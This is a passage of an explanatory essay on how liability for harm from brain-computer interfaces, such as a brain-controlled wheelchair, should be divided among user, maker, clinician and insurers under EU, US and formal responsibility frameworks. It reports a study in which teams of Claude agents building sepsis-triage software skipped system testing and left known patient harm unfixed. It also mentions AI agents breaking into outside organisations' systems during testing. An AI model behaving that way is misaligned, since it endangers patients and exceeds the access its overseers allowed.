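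This works for careless users but not for Bob, because the guilty mind and the act must occur at the same time. If he turned the arm on at breakfast and only decided at noon to punch Alex, he had no guilty mind at breakfast. Some users can't make even the earlier movement. Rainey (2024), in *An Anticipatory Approach to Ethico-Legal Implications of Future Neurotechnology*, points out that somebody in total paralysis can be active in the world without moving.

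To solve this problem, the law could count the firing of Bob's neurons as the bodily movement. But neurons fire whenever anybody thinks, so Paul's daydream about throwing water at his colleague would also count as an act, which would weaken the protection for thoughts. The law could instead treat the robotic arm as part of Bob's body. That is plausible for an arm attached to his shoulder, but much less so for a robot in another building or a bank transfer.

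It seems better to define an act by control, so that it includes whatever a person deliberately commands through a body or a device. This preserves the purpose of the act requirement, because Bob would face punishment for giving a command and not for imagining one. It would also protect Ana, who gave no command to turn. A prosecutor would instead have to argue that she was criminally negligent in driving down the corridor as she did, which usually requires much worse carelessness than a civil claim does.

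### When nobody can tell who started the movement

A definition based on control is only useful if a court can find out whether there was a command. But it may remain unclear whether the person or the BCI initiated a particular movement, a difficulty that Bublitz, Wolkenstein and colleagues call an epistemic gap in *Legal liabilities of BCI-users* (2019).

In a criminal case, this lack of evidence favours the accused. Prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Bob meant to punch Alex. If they can't use the device's log to refute his claim that the arm misread him, he may go free.

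Courts often face a milder version of this problem, since they can't observe anyone's intentions and have to infer them from the circumstances. One punch might be a decoding error, but three punches after a threat probably aren't. Intent is harder to infer from a single brief movement with no obvious motive, as in most accidents.

In a civil case, the injured person usually has to prove the claim, so the same uncertainty can leave them without compensation. Ana's log would at least show that the copilot added the turn, but a log of decoded commands can't show whether they were decoded correctly.

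### Was Ana negligent?

Bublitz and colleagues applied general legal principles, mainly from the European civil law tradition, to typical accidents with brain-computer interfaces. They found that users will usually be responsible, even if a computer was controlling the harmful event and even if it relied on a self-learning algorithm, according to a summary published by the INTERFACES research project. Deploying a machine that may foreseeably produce unforeseeable consequences is enough to make a person negligent or reckless.

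This principle would make Königs's engineer negligent, because she couldn't predict precisely what her untested vehicle would do. But taken literally, it would also make nearly every BCI user negligent just for using the device, because they know that decoders make mistakes. Negligence also depends on whether taking the risk was unreasonable.

*Applying the Brain-Computer Interface Discourse to Negligence* (Kiel-Chisholm, 2024) applies Australian negligence law to a driver with brain-controlled prosthetic legs who fails to give way at a junction and hits another car. The driver owes other road users the same duty of care as any other driver. Under statutes such as Queensland's, the driver breached that duty if the risk was foreseeable and not insignificant, and a reasonable person in the driver's position would have taken precautions. Courts weigh at least four factors to decide whether a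 reasonable person would have taken them. Applied to Ana, these factors lead to different conclusions about two of her choices.

| Factor | Going out in the chair | Passing somebody beside a door at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | Low | Higher, if the chair has pulled towards doors before |
| Seriousness of harm | Could break a hip | Could break a hip |
| Burden of avoiding it | She would have to stay at home | She would arrive a few seconds later |
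| Social value of the activity | High | Almost none |

The legal test therefore agrees with the earlier moral verdict that Ana could reasonably go out but should have slowed down if she had some warning. Kiel-Chisholm adds that reasonable precautions include training to control the device and learn its limits. If Ana had skipped a session on how the copilot behaves near doors, that would count against her.

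Courts usually ask what a reasonable person would have done and ignore the defendant's own limitations. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), English judges held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. But in *McHale v Watson* (1966), the High Court of Australia judged a 12-year-old boy, who had injured a girl's eye, by the standard of a child his age. Kiel-Chisholm suggests that BCI users might also qualify for a different standard, because a BCI doesn't work as well as a biological limb.

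Like the boy, Ana can't get rid of her limitation by practising more. However, if the law holds her to a lower standard, more of the people she injures will get no compensation from her, though they did nothing to deserve that. This objection is weaker if the standard allows only for what she can't do, such as stopping within half a second. It would still require her to slow down, which she can do as easily as anybody else.

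Bublitz and colleagues propose two changes to the law that seem to conflict. They think strict liability is the right standard in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for harm from such unpredictable machines. They also suggest reconsidering negligence for BCIs that restore lost abilities, partly because the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities commits states to supporting disabled people's independence. Strict liability would make Ana pay even if she had been careful, while a softer negligence rule would excuse her more often.

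Strict liability can be combined with a softer negligence standard. Under strict liability, the bystander would be compensated without anybody having to settle whether Ana or the copilot started the turn. The softer negligence standard would keep Ana from being judged careless or punished for mistakes she could hardly avoid. German law already makes the keepers of cars strictly liable for injuries, though it exempts slow vehicles, which would include most wheelchairs. But the combination is fair to Ana only if she can get affordable insurance. Without it, strict liability could take away the independence that the softer standard is meant to protect.

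Bublitz and colleagues also encourage researchers, engineers and doctors to write standards for permissible uses and risks, which courts could consult. A rule about how fast a BCI wheelchair may pass a pedestrian would help Ana both before and after an accident.

### A stimulator as an excuse

The law of negligence looks different when the device acts on the user's brain. Rainey imagines a court case, 40 years from now, between two drivers, Smith and Jones, who crashed while wearing devices meant to improve concentration. Both say they can't be to blame, Smith because his device made him an exceptionally careful driver, and Jones because his device was influencing his brain and he wasn't fully in control.

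If the manufacturers testified in defense of their claims about how well the device works, they would help Smith but also support Jones's argument that it took over part of his control. Rainey thinks that the case would depend heavily on which effects the drivers could foresee, and that users aren't straightforwardly responsible for the mental state that an automatic device produces.

Neither defence seems strong in a civil court. Smith could have concentrated intensely and still driven too fast, and a court would judge his driving. Jones chose to wear the device on the road, so he is in effect admitting that he drove under an influence he couldn't control. He would have a better case if the maker had assured him it was safe for driving.

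### Suing the maker in Europe

The bystander may prefer to sue the chair's maker, which chose the copilot's bias towards doors and probably has more money than Ana. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and makes clear that software is a product. The maker's liability is strict, so the bystander needn't prove that the engineers were careless, only that the chair was defective and that the defect caused damage.

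A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, any ability the product has to keep learning after sale, and the specific needs of the intended users. Those needs matter for Ana's chair, because a maker that sells to people who can't brake quickly has to design for them. The copilot turned towards a door without checking whether the combined movement would hit anyone, and a court seems very unlikely to find this safe enough.

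Proving a defect could be difficult, since the maker may have the only readable log. But if the bystander presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose what it has, in an understandable form where this is proportionate. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the chair was defective. It also presumes a defect if the chair did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. Once the bystander has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect.

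Another presumption applies when a case remains too hard to prove even after disclosure, for example because of technical complexity. The bystander then has to show only that a defect or the causal link, whichever is in doubt, is likely. According to DataGuidance, people suing over an AI system can show that they face excessive difficulties without explaining how that particular system works. The maker can rebut all of these presumptions.

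These rules largely close the epistemic gap for the bystander, but not completely, because a maker can't disclose a recording that the chair never made. A careless maker might prefer to keep poor logs, though the bystander could argue that the missing data made the claim excessively difficult to prove.

The directive also helps the bystander if Ana was partly to blame. Her share of the blame doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the bystander, so the maker could owe the whole sum and then try to recover some of it from Ana under national law. In the Benavides case in Florida, by contrast, Tesla owed only its 33 percent share of the compensatory damages. If Ana herself had been injured, her carelessness could have reduced what the maker owed her.

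The maker can't avoid liability by blaming a software update it supplied, or by showing that the fault appeared only after the sale, if the software was still under its control. It is also liable for defective components it built in. If another company had supplied the copilot, the bystander could sue that company too. A hospital that substantially modified the chair could legally become a manufacturer, a possibility that Ampovska (2026) examines for AI medical devices. Adjusting α within the range the maker had allowed for probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification.

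In a 2026 article in *AI & Society*, İpek and colleagues argue that the directive is still better suited to identifiable technical defects and fairly stable products than to AI-driven BCIs. They see gaps where harm comes from value judgements built into an algorithm, from a product that keeps adapting after sale, or from long chains of contributors. They call for transparency, traceability and additional insurance.

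Their point about adaptation seems overstated, since the directive covers both learning and updates. Their point about value judgements is stronger. The door's prior of 0.8, for example, was a design choice, and a court would have to decide how much extra risk to bystanders was acceptable in return for getting most users through doors faster. The directive's standard, "the safety that a person is entitled to expect", gives little guidance for a device that hardly anybody has used.

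### Which countries are ready?

The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (9 December in the original text, corrected in May). A chair sold earlier stays under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or an update could bring an older product under the new ones.

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that, less than four months before the deadline, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken only first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government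 still hadn't put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

The delay matters because a directive doesn't by itself create duties for private companies. Until Austria implements the directive, somebody injured in Vienna has to rely on existing Austrian law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The injured person might instead be able to sue the state for the delay, but that is a slow way to recover medical costs.

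### The law that Europe dropped

The directive covers defective products, so it doesn't help the bystander bring a claim against Ana or her clinician for careless use of a product that wasn't defective. The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Suppose Ana's clinic had failed to recalibrate the decoder as instructed. Under this proposal, the bystander would still have had to prove that failure, and that the chair's turn caused the injury. But if the poor calibration was reasonably likely to have influenced the turn, the court could have presumed that it did.

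The Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025, so each country's own law still governs claims based on fault. *Neurorights in BCI Applications* (Gatt, Caggiano and colleagues, 2025) mentions problems with the proposal's criteria for assigning liability and with harmonising national laws.

The debate resumed in October 2026, after AI agents got into outside organisations' systems during testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, saw gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintained that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

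The critics have a point about compensation. The AI Act lets regulators fine a company, but a fine doesn't pay the victim. The product liability directive may not help either. A maker isn't liable if it proves that it hadn't placed the product on the market or put it into service, so an AI that escapes from a test could fall outside the directive.

### Federal approval in the United States

American product liability law comes mostly from the states. Berbari and Laws say it is unsettled whether AI software counts as a "product". Ana's chair is a tangible object, so a copilot built into it would probably count as part of the chair. It is less clear whether a copilot she downloaded separately would count as a product.

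FDA approval can be a bigger obstacle to a lawsuit over a medical device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), Charles Riegel and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law after a balloon catheter burst in his artery during heart treatment. They claimed, among other things, that the catheter's design was defective. The Supreme Court ruled against them eight to one because the FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, which requires its most demanding review.

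The decision depended on a 1976 federal law that bars states from adding to or departing from federal safety requirements for medical devices. The Court reasoned that a jury verdict imposes a requirement just as a state regulation does. If a jury finds an FDA-approved design defective, the maker faces two conflicting standards. The majority also worried that juries see the injured patient but not the patients whom the device helped. Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to protect patients and hadn't meant to take away their right to sue.

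ACSH's *My Subconscious Made Me Do It*, an article on the legal problems of BCIs, points out that this makes the thoroughness of the FDA's review more important. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), where it allowed claims over a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared merely because it was similar to an older product. The Court later noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each premarket approval review, compared with 20 on each of the simpler clearances.

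So an injured person's rights can depend on which route a device took to the market. Medtronic's adaptive brain stimulator has premarket approval, and makers of implanted BCIs will probably need it too. Claims over a device with this approval survive if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty, for example by building the device differently from the approved design. This exception won't usually help if the approved design is the problem, as with the bias towards doors. Benavides's family didn't face this obstacle, because federal regulators don't approve each car design before sale.

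### Who could still go uncompensated?

If the FDA had given Ana's chair premarket approval, the bystander probably couldn't sue the maker over its design. The obstacle is the duty that the lawsuit would impose, so it applies even though the bystander never chose to use the device. The rule protects the company that chose the copilot's behaviour, but not Ana, who had to accept it. The bystander is left to sue Ana, who may have been careful, may have no money, or both.

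In Europe, the first people harmed by an unknown risk may get no compensation. A maker isn't liable if, while it controlled the product, scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence wouldn't cover the bias towards doors, which a simple test could have revealed, but it might cover an unprecedented effect of Patient X's learning implant. Parziale notes that the defence gives makers of AI medical devices inconsistent incentives, and asks whether they should be strictly liable. Countries can drop the defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland excludes it while Germany mostly keeps it, so the same injury could be compensated in Finland but not in Germany.

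The directive also doesn't cover people who lose only money. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. If Leon's sister gave up her removal van because his speech device had produced a promise to help, she couldn't recover the cost from its maker. Patient X might be able to claim for a manic episode and the losses that followed, perhaps including money she had to repay her brother, but her brother couldn't sue the maker for that money himself.

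The right to compensation also expires, normally ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A person who gets a brain implant at 30 may hope to keep it for much longer than ten years. If it fails suddenly in the twelfth year and the maker hasn't substantially modified it, the patient is too late to claim. The directive may not cover research devices at all if nobody has sold them or put them into commercial use.

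Finally, the bystander could be hurt even though everyone took proper care. Suppose Ana was driving slowly, the maker had tested the chair thoroughly, and the decoder made one of the rare errors that no existing decoder can avoid. Ana wasn't negligent, and a court might find that the chair was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect. Unless the law made her or the maker liable without fault or defect, the bystander would have to pay for the broken hip.

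## How should responsibility be divided among user, maker and clinician?

After Ana's collision, different people may have to pay for the bystander's hip injury, explain what happened, and fix the chair. Knowing how much each party contributed would still help, and computer scientists have proposed several ways to calculate this. Ana's case is simple enough to do the calculations by hand.

### Putting a number on Ana's share

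The arbitration weight would give the copilot 60 percent and Ana 40, but it only records how much each command counted in the steering.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close each contribution came to being decisive. Their degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that contribution. If a candidate wins an election 11 to 0, five voters would have to switch sides before any one of the others could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. The chair would have missed the bystander if either Ana's input or the copilot's had been absent, so N is 0 for both and each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

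These degrees add up to 2, so they aren't shares. The Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its members, does give shares. To calculate it, we add the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and average the difference each one makes when added. Neither Ana's command nor the copilot's causes a collision by itself, so the first one added makes a difference of 0 and the second makes a difference of 1. Each comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 1/2. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, argue that the Shapley value is the only way to divide a group's blame that has certain desirable properties.

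| Measure | Ana | Copilot | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration weight | 0.4 | 0.6 | How much each command counted in the steering |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | How close each input came to being decisive |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | The average difference each input makes |

All these numbers would be the same if Ana had known exactly what the copilot would do and had kept going because she wanted to hit the bystander. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, and that moral judgements seem to need both.

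They do offer a separate measure of blame that depends on what people knew. For example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. To apply this to Ana, we would have to choose between what she believed about the chair and what she should have believed. The formula works with either, so it doesn't settle the disputed question.

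The Shapley value also depends on who is counted as a contributor. If we add the engineers who left out the final safety check, we count three necessary contributions and each gets 1/3. If we also add the colleague who set the prior for the door, each gets 1/4. Ana's share has fallen from 1/2 to 1/4, although her actions are the same.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) adapt the Shapley value to account for what each party could have done. In their example, two driverless cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop 20 percent of the time and the second 60 percent. The first car's share of responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because the first had a better chance of preventing the crash. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to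 neither car because it is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked.

Suppose that Ana had time to send a stop command but didn't, and that the command would have failed 40 percent of the time. The safety check that the maker left out would have failed 5 percent of the time. If both had tried to prevent the collision, it would have happened 2 percent of the time. The method averages the difference that each omission makes when the other party does its best and when it doesn't:

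maker: ½ × (0.40 − 0.02) + ½ × (1 − 0.05) = 0.665

Ana: ½ × (0.05 − 0.02) + ½ × (1 − 0.40) = 0.315

This fits the intuition that Ana's unreliable brake should count in her favour. But suppose the best check the maker's engineers could have built would fail half the time. The maker's number falls to 0.35 and Ana's rises to 0.45, although nothing about her has changed. It would be strange to hold a user more responsible because the maker was less competent. This example suggests that Mu and Najib are right not to claim that they have formalised moral responsibility.

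Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that Shapley-based methods tend to blame whoever contributes most to a task. They consider systems in which an AI passes difficult decisions to a person, and ask whether the bad outcome would also have happened if the person had made every decision. If not, they hold the AI responsible, along with whoever designed the mechanism for requesting help. Under a similar rule, the copilot and its designers would be responsible, because Ana would have missed the bystander on her own. That seems right if the turn took her by surprise. But under the same rule they would still be responsible if she had ignored a week of warnings.

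Measures like these may be more useful before an accident. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) estimate the person's average share of a system's output over many uses. They found that this share is often low even when the person has major functions, and concluded that a policy of keeping humans "in the loop" can be misleading. A designer could use the model to discover that Ana had a duty but little power to carry it out. But a low share isn't always an excuse, because a supervisor who approves everything the machine proposes adds nothing to the output, whether they were powerless or just lazy.

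*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) notes that the numbers assigned to events may mean nothing individually but still rank the events by how much they mattered. An investigator could use such a ranking to decide what to look into first, but shouldn't use it to decide how much anyone owes.

### When no single person could have prevented it

Some researchers ask whether someone is responsible, rather than how responsible they are. Jiang and Naumov count someone as responsible for a bad outcome if that person had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. If nobody had such a strategy, the bad outcome leaves a responsibility gap.

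Suppose a hospital committee of three, Amir, Beth and Carl, votes by secret ballot on whether to buy a dangerous wheelchair. The majority wins, and all three vote yes. If any one of them had voted no, the hospital would still have bought the chair by two votes to one. No single member could have prevented the purchase, so by this definition none of them is responsible.

The gap would remain even if they voted aloud, one after another. Amir, who votes first, can't stop the purchase because the other two can outvote him. After Amir's yes, Beth can't stop it either, because Carl could supply the second yes. Once Beth has also said yes, Carl's vote makes no difference.

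*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) addresses the gap by asking who is responsible for it. If Beth had voted no, the vote would have been tied and Carl would have decided it. The committee might still have bought the chair, but Carl would then have been responsible. So Beth could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible for a bad purchase. Amir could have done the same, because if he had voted no, Beth could have blocked the purchase with a second no. Amir and Beth therefore have what Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility, which closes the gap.

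Other cases need more levels. Three factories decide in turn whether to dump waste in a river, and the waste from any one of them would kill the fish. If all three dump, nobody is responsible at the first level, because none could have guaranteed that the others would not dump. Nobody is responsible at the second level either, because the first factory had already dumped before the others chose. The first factory is responsible at the third level. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* parties each act once, in a fixed order and knowing what the earlier ones did, *n* levels are always enough.

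The three-member committee needed only two levels, so the number of parties is only an upper limit on the number of levels needed. Checking whether *d* levels are enough is Π(2d+1)-complete, which roughly means that the problem gets harder with each level and that computer scientists don't expect to find a fast method that works for every case. Anybody can do the check on paper for three committee members, but it could be hopeless when an agent splits its task among thousands of subagents.

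The idea is also useful without the mathematics. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews because the committee chair never assigned a reviewer. No reviewer failed in a duty, but the chair is responsible for nobody having one. If nobody had the job of testing Ana's wheelchair beside a door, we should ask whose job it was to assign it.

The theorem doesn't cover Ana's turn, because she and the copilot both acted many times. It better fits the longer sequence of events in which the maker designs the chair, the clinician adjusts it and Ana drives it. Even then, it assumes the clinician knows what the maker did, which may not be true if the maker never disclosed the bias towards doors.

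The definition is also a poor guide to blame. Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit him from behind. He could have prevented the collision by driving on, but the lorry was too heavy to stop in time whatever its driver did. Their definition therefore makes the uncle responsible and not the lorry driver, though most people would want to know why the lorry was following so closely. Ana could also have guaranteed the bystander's safety by staying at home, but nobody should blame her for going out.

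Friedenberg and Halpern would judge the committee as a group. In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so none thinks holding back would make a difference. Friedenberg and Halpern argue that the group's blame should depend on how hard it would have been for its members to coordinate. Coordinating would have been easy for the committee, whose members only had to discuss the chair before voting. Using the Shapley value to divide the group's blame would then give each member a third.

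### A safety lead for a team of agents

Knowing that everyone is partly responsible doesn't ensure that anyone acts. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in teams of AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose between safety and savings.

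The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model in each comparison. With the most capable of the five models, the team's software detected sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

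Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system, to notice that it was harming patients, or to try to fix it if they noticed. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the difference between single agents and teams. In a second task, recommending news articles, these behaviours accounted for much less of the difference.

The most reliable remedy for the gap was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Naming a lead without written requirements also helped, but less consistently. Making every programmer personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't close the gap, and neither did having the agents review each other's work.

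Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's Claude models, and people may behave differently. The study measured whether agents prevented harm, not whether they deserved blame for failing to. Still, the result is a useful warning for the makers of Ana's chair. One engineer could have set the prior and another written the blending software, each assuming that somebody else was checking where the chair would go. Even if a company tells all its engineers that they are responsible for safety, it may still need one person who can stop the chair from going on sale.

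### Proposals for filling the gaps

Somebody could volunteer to be responsible. In a book on moral answerability, Kiener (2025) argues that a declaration can make somebody answerable for harm caused by an AI, much as a patient's consent can make an operation permissible. The declaration can come before or after the harm. Kiener rejects a stronger proposal by Champagne and Tonkens, in which a military commander accepts blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener seems right, since signing a form can't make somebody deserve punishment.

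The main problem is that the wrong person may volunteer to take responsibility. The maker knows most about the copilot but has a reason to stay silent, and could add a clause to Ana's contract in which she accepts responsibility for the chair. She would then have to answer for software that she can't explain. The declaration is most useful when it comes from somebody who can investigate the accident and change the machine. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* proposes that the people involved in medical AI take on the responsibility together. That is fairer to each of them, but the bystander could receive several apologies without an explanation. The agents in the sepsis experiment show how easily a shared duty can be left with nobody taking it on.

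Strict liability for whoever profits would make the maker pay for accidents, even if no one was careless. It would go further than Europe's product liability rules, which require a defect. The maker earns money from every chair, can add the cost of accidents to the price, and can redesign the copilot. Suppose 1,000 chairs cause two injuries a year, and each injury costs $100,000. That adds $200 a year to the cost of each chair, which sounds affordable.

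But a single brain injury could cost several million dollars. With so few customers, a small company might stop making the chairs, and people like Ana would lose the ability to get around. It is also unclear who profits. The clinic charges for fitting the chair, and Ana benefits from it most, though it would be perverse to make her pay for that reason.

Insurance or a no-fault fund spreads the cost of a very expensive accident. The fund would pay for the bystander's hip before anyone worked out who turned the chair. The strongest objection is that makers have less reason to prevent accidents if others pay for them. The fund could charge more for chairs with bad records and recover its money from anyone who had been careless, but it would need good information about accidents to do so. The fund also can't give the bystander an explanation or satisfy the desire for retribution that Danaher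 worried about.

Others would hold the machine itself responsible. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues that AI systems can deserve blame. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* reports that the philosopher Christian List has suggested treating some AIs like group agents, such as companies, and giving them a form of moral and legal responsibility. But a company has money to pay damages and directors who can change what it does, and the machine has neither. The law could require every chair to have its own fund, but that would be a form of insurance.

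The philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä have discussed hybrid agents, which are made up of people and robots. We could say that Ana and her copilot formed such an agent and that together they hit the bystander. This describes the turn quite well. But if a court fined the pair, Ana would have to pay, even though she had the least control over the design, because the copilot has no money and the designers aren't part of the pair.

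Finally, each party could have duties that depend on its role, with logs to record whether it carried them out. People would then know what to do before anybody gets hurt, and Ana, the clinician and the maker could be judged separately without calculating how much each contributed to the turn. But everybody can carry out their own duties and still miss a danger that nobody was assigned to handle. The agents in the sepsis experiment did something like this when they saw a problem but treated it as outside their assigned task.

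The best arrangement probably combines several of these. Assigning duties by role is the most useful starting point, provided that someone has the duty to look after the whole chair. Insurance can then cover the harm that remains when everyone has done their job.

### More than three parties

Others besides the user, maker and clinician may share responsibility. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, addressed what it calls neuro-AI infrastructures in a September 2026 statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*. These infrastructures include the devices as well as the data, models, cloud services and business practices through which companies collect brain data and use it to build new products.

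Ana's copilot might have learned its preference for doors from thousands of other people's journeys. The company that supplied the model might never have seen her chair, and the maker might not know how the model was trained. An arrangement that assigned no responsibility beyond the maker would leave out the supplier, which could fix the same fault in every product that used the model.

*Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists five recommendations: protect brain data and what companies infer from it, develop the technology responsibly, protect people when others use such data to make important decisions about them, build public capacity to govern these systems, and check whether EU law is adequate. None of these divides liability among the user, the maker and the clinician. The review of EU law would be a good opportunity to consider how to divide it.

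In November, the group and the EU's chief scientific advisors also called for incident reporting and learning from near misses, in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. Near misses may be the most valuable information available about a chair like Ana's. If ten users report that their chairs pulled towards a door, the maker can correct the prior before anyone is injured.

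### Who should do what for Ana's chair

Before Ana takes the chair home, the duties could look like this.

| Party | Duties before an accident | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Test the chair with people standing beside doors; check the final movement before it reaches the wheels; disclose known biases; name a safety lead who can block a release | Test results, release decision, instructions to clinics |
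| Clinician | Calibrate the decoder; measure how long Ana takes to stop; set a safe speed; repeat the tests after important updates | Calibration record, stopping times, speed settings |
| Ana | Complete the training; slow down near people where the chair is known to pull; report unexpected turns | Training record, reports to the clinic |
| Insurer or fund | Cover injuries to bystanders without proof of fault | Policy in force before delivery |

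The speed setting shows how the duties depend on each other. Suppose the bystander is 1.5 metres away, Ana needs a second to notice a wrong turn, and the decoder needs up to 1.5 seconds to confirm her stop command. At one metre a second, the command could come too late. If the clinician halves the speed, the chair travels up to 1.25 metres before the brakes start, which leaves at least 25 centimetres for braking. The clinician can work this out only if the maker discloses the decoder's delay, and Ana can't be expected to work it out while driving.

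The maker's safety lead should also be responsible for any task that none of these lists covers. For example, if an update changes the decoder's delay, the lead has to make sure that somebody tells the clinics.

After the collision, Ana should stop, help if she can, and say honestly what she was trying to do. The clinician should keep the chair's settings as they were and explain how they were chosen. The maker should preserve the log, give an independent investigator a readable copy, and find out whether other chairs have the same fault. If they do, it should limit their speed near doors until it has a fix. The insurer should pay for the bystander's treatment straight away and argue with the others about reimbursement later.

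The bystander should also have one person to ask for an explanation. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* argues that many people are responsible for the harm AI causes, and that the real difficulty is dealing with so many of them in practice. An injured person shouldn't have to go from Ana to the clinic to the maker, hearing from each that the others know more. The maker's safety lead is the best choice, because the lead can find out what the copilot did and has the authority to change it.

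Blame then depends on who neglected which duties. If the maker never tested the chair beside a door and Ana had no warning, the maker is to blame and should reimburse the insurer. If the maker disclosed the bias and the clinician ignored it, the clinician shares the blame, but the maker still has to explain why it sold a chair with no final safety check. If Ana ignored a pull she knew about, she deserves some blame too, but that doesn't excuse the maker.

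If the investigator finds that the user, maker and clinician all did what they should have, nobody deserves blame for the broken hip. The insurer still pays for the injury, and the safety lead has to explain to the bystander what happened and whether it could happen again.
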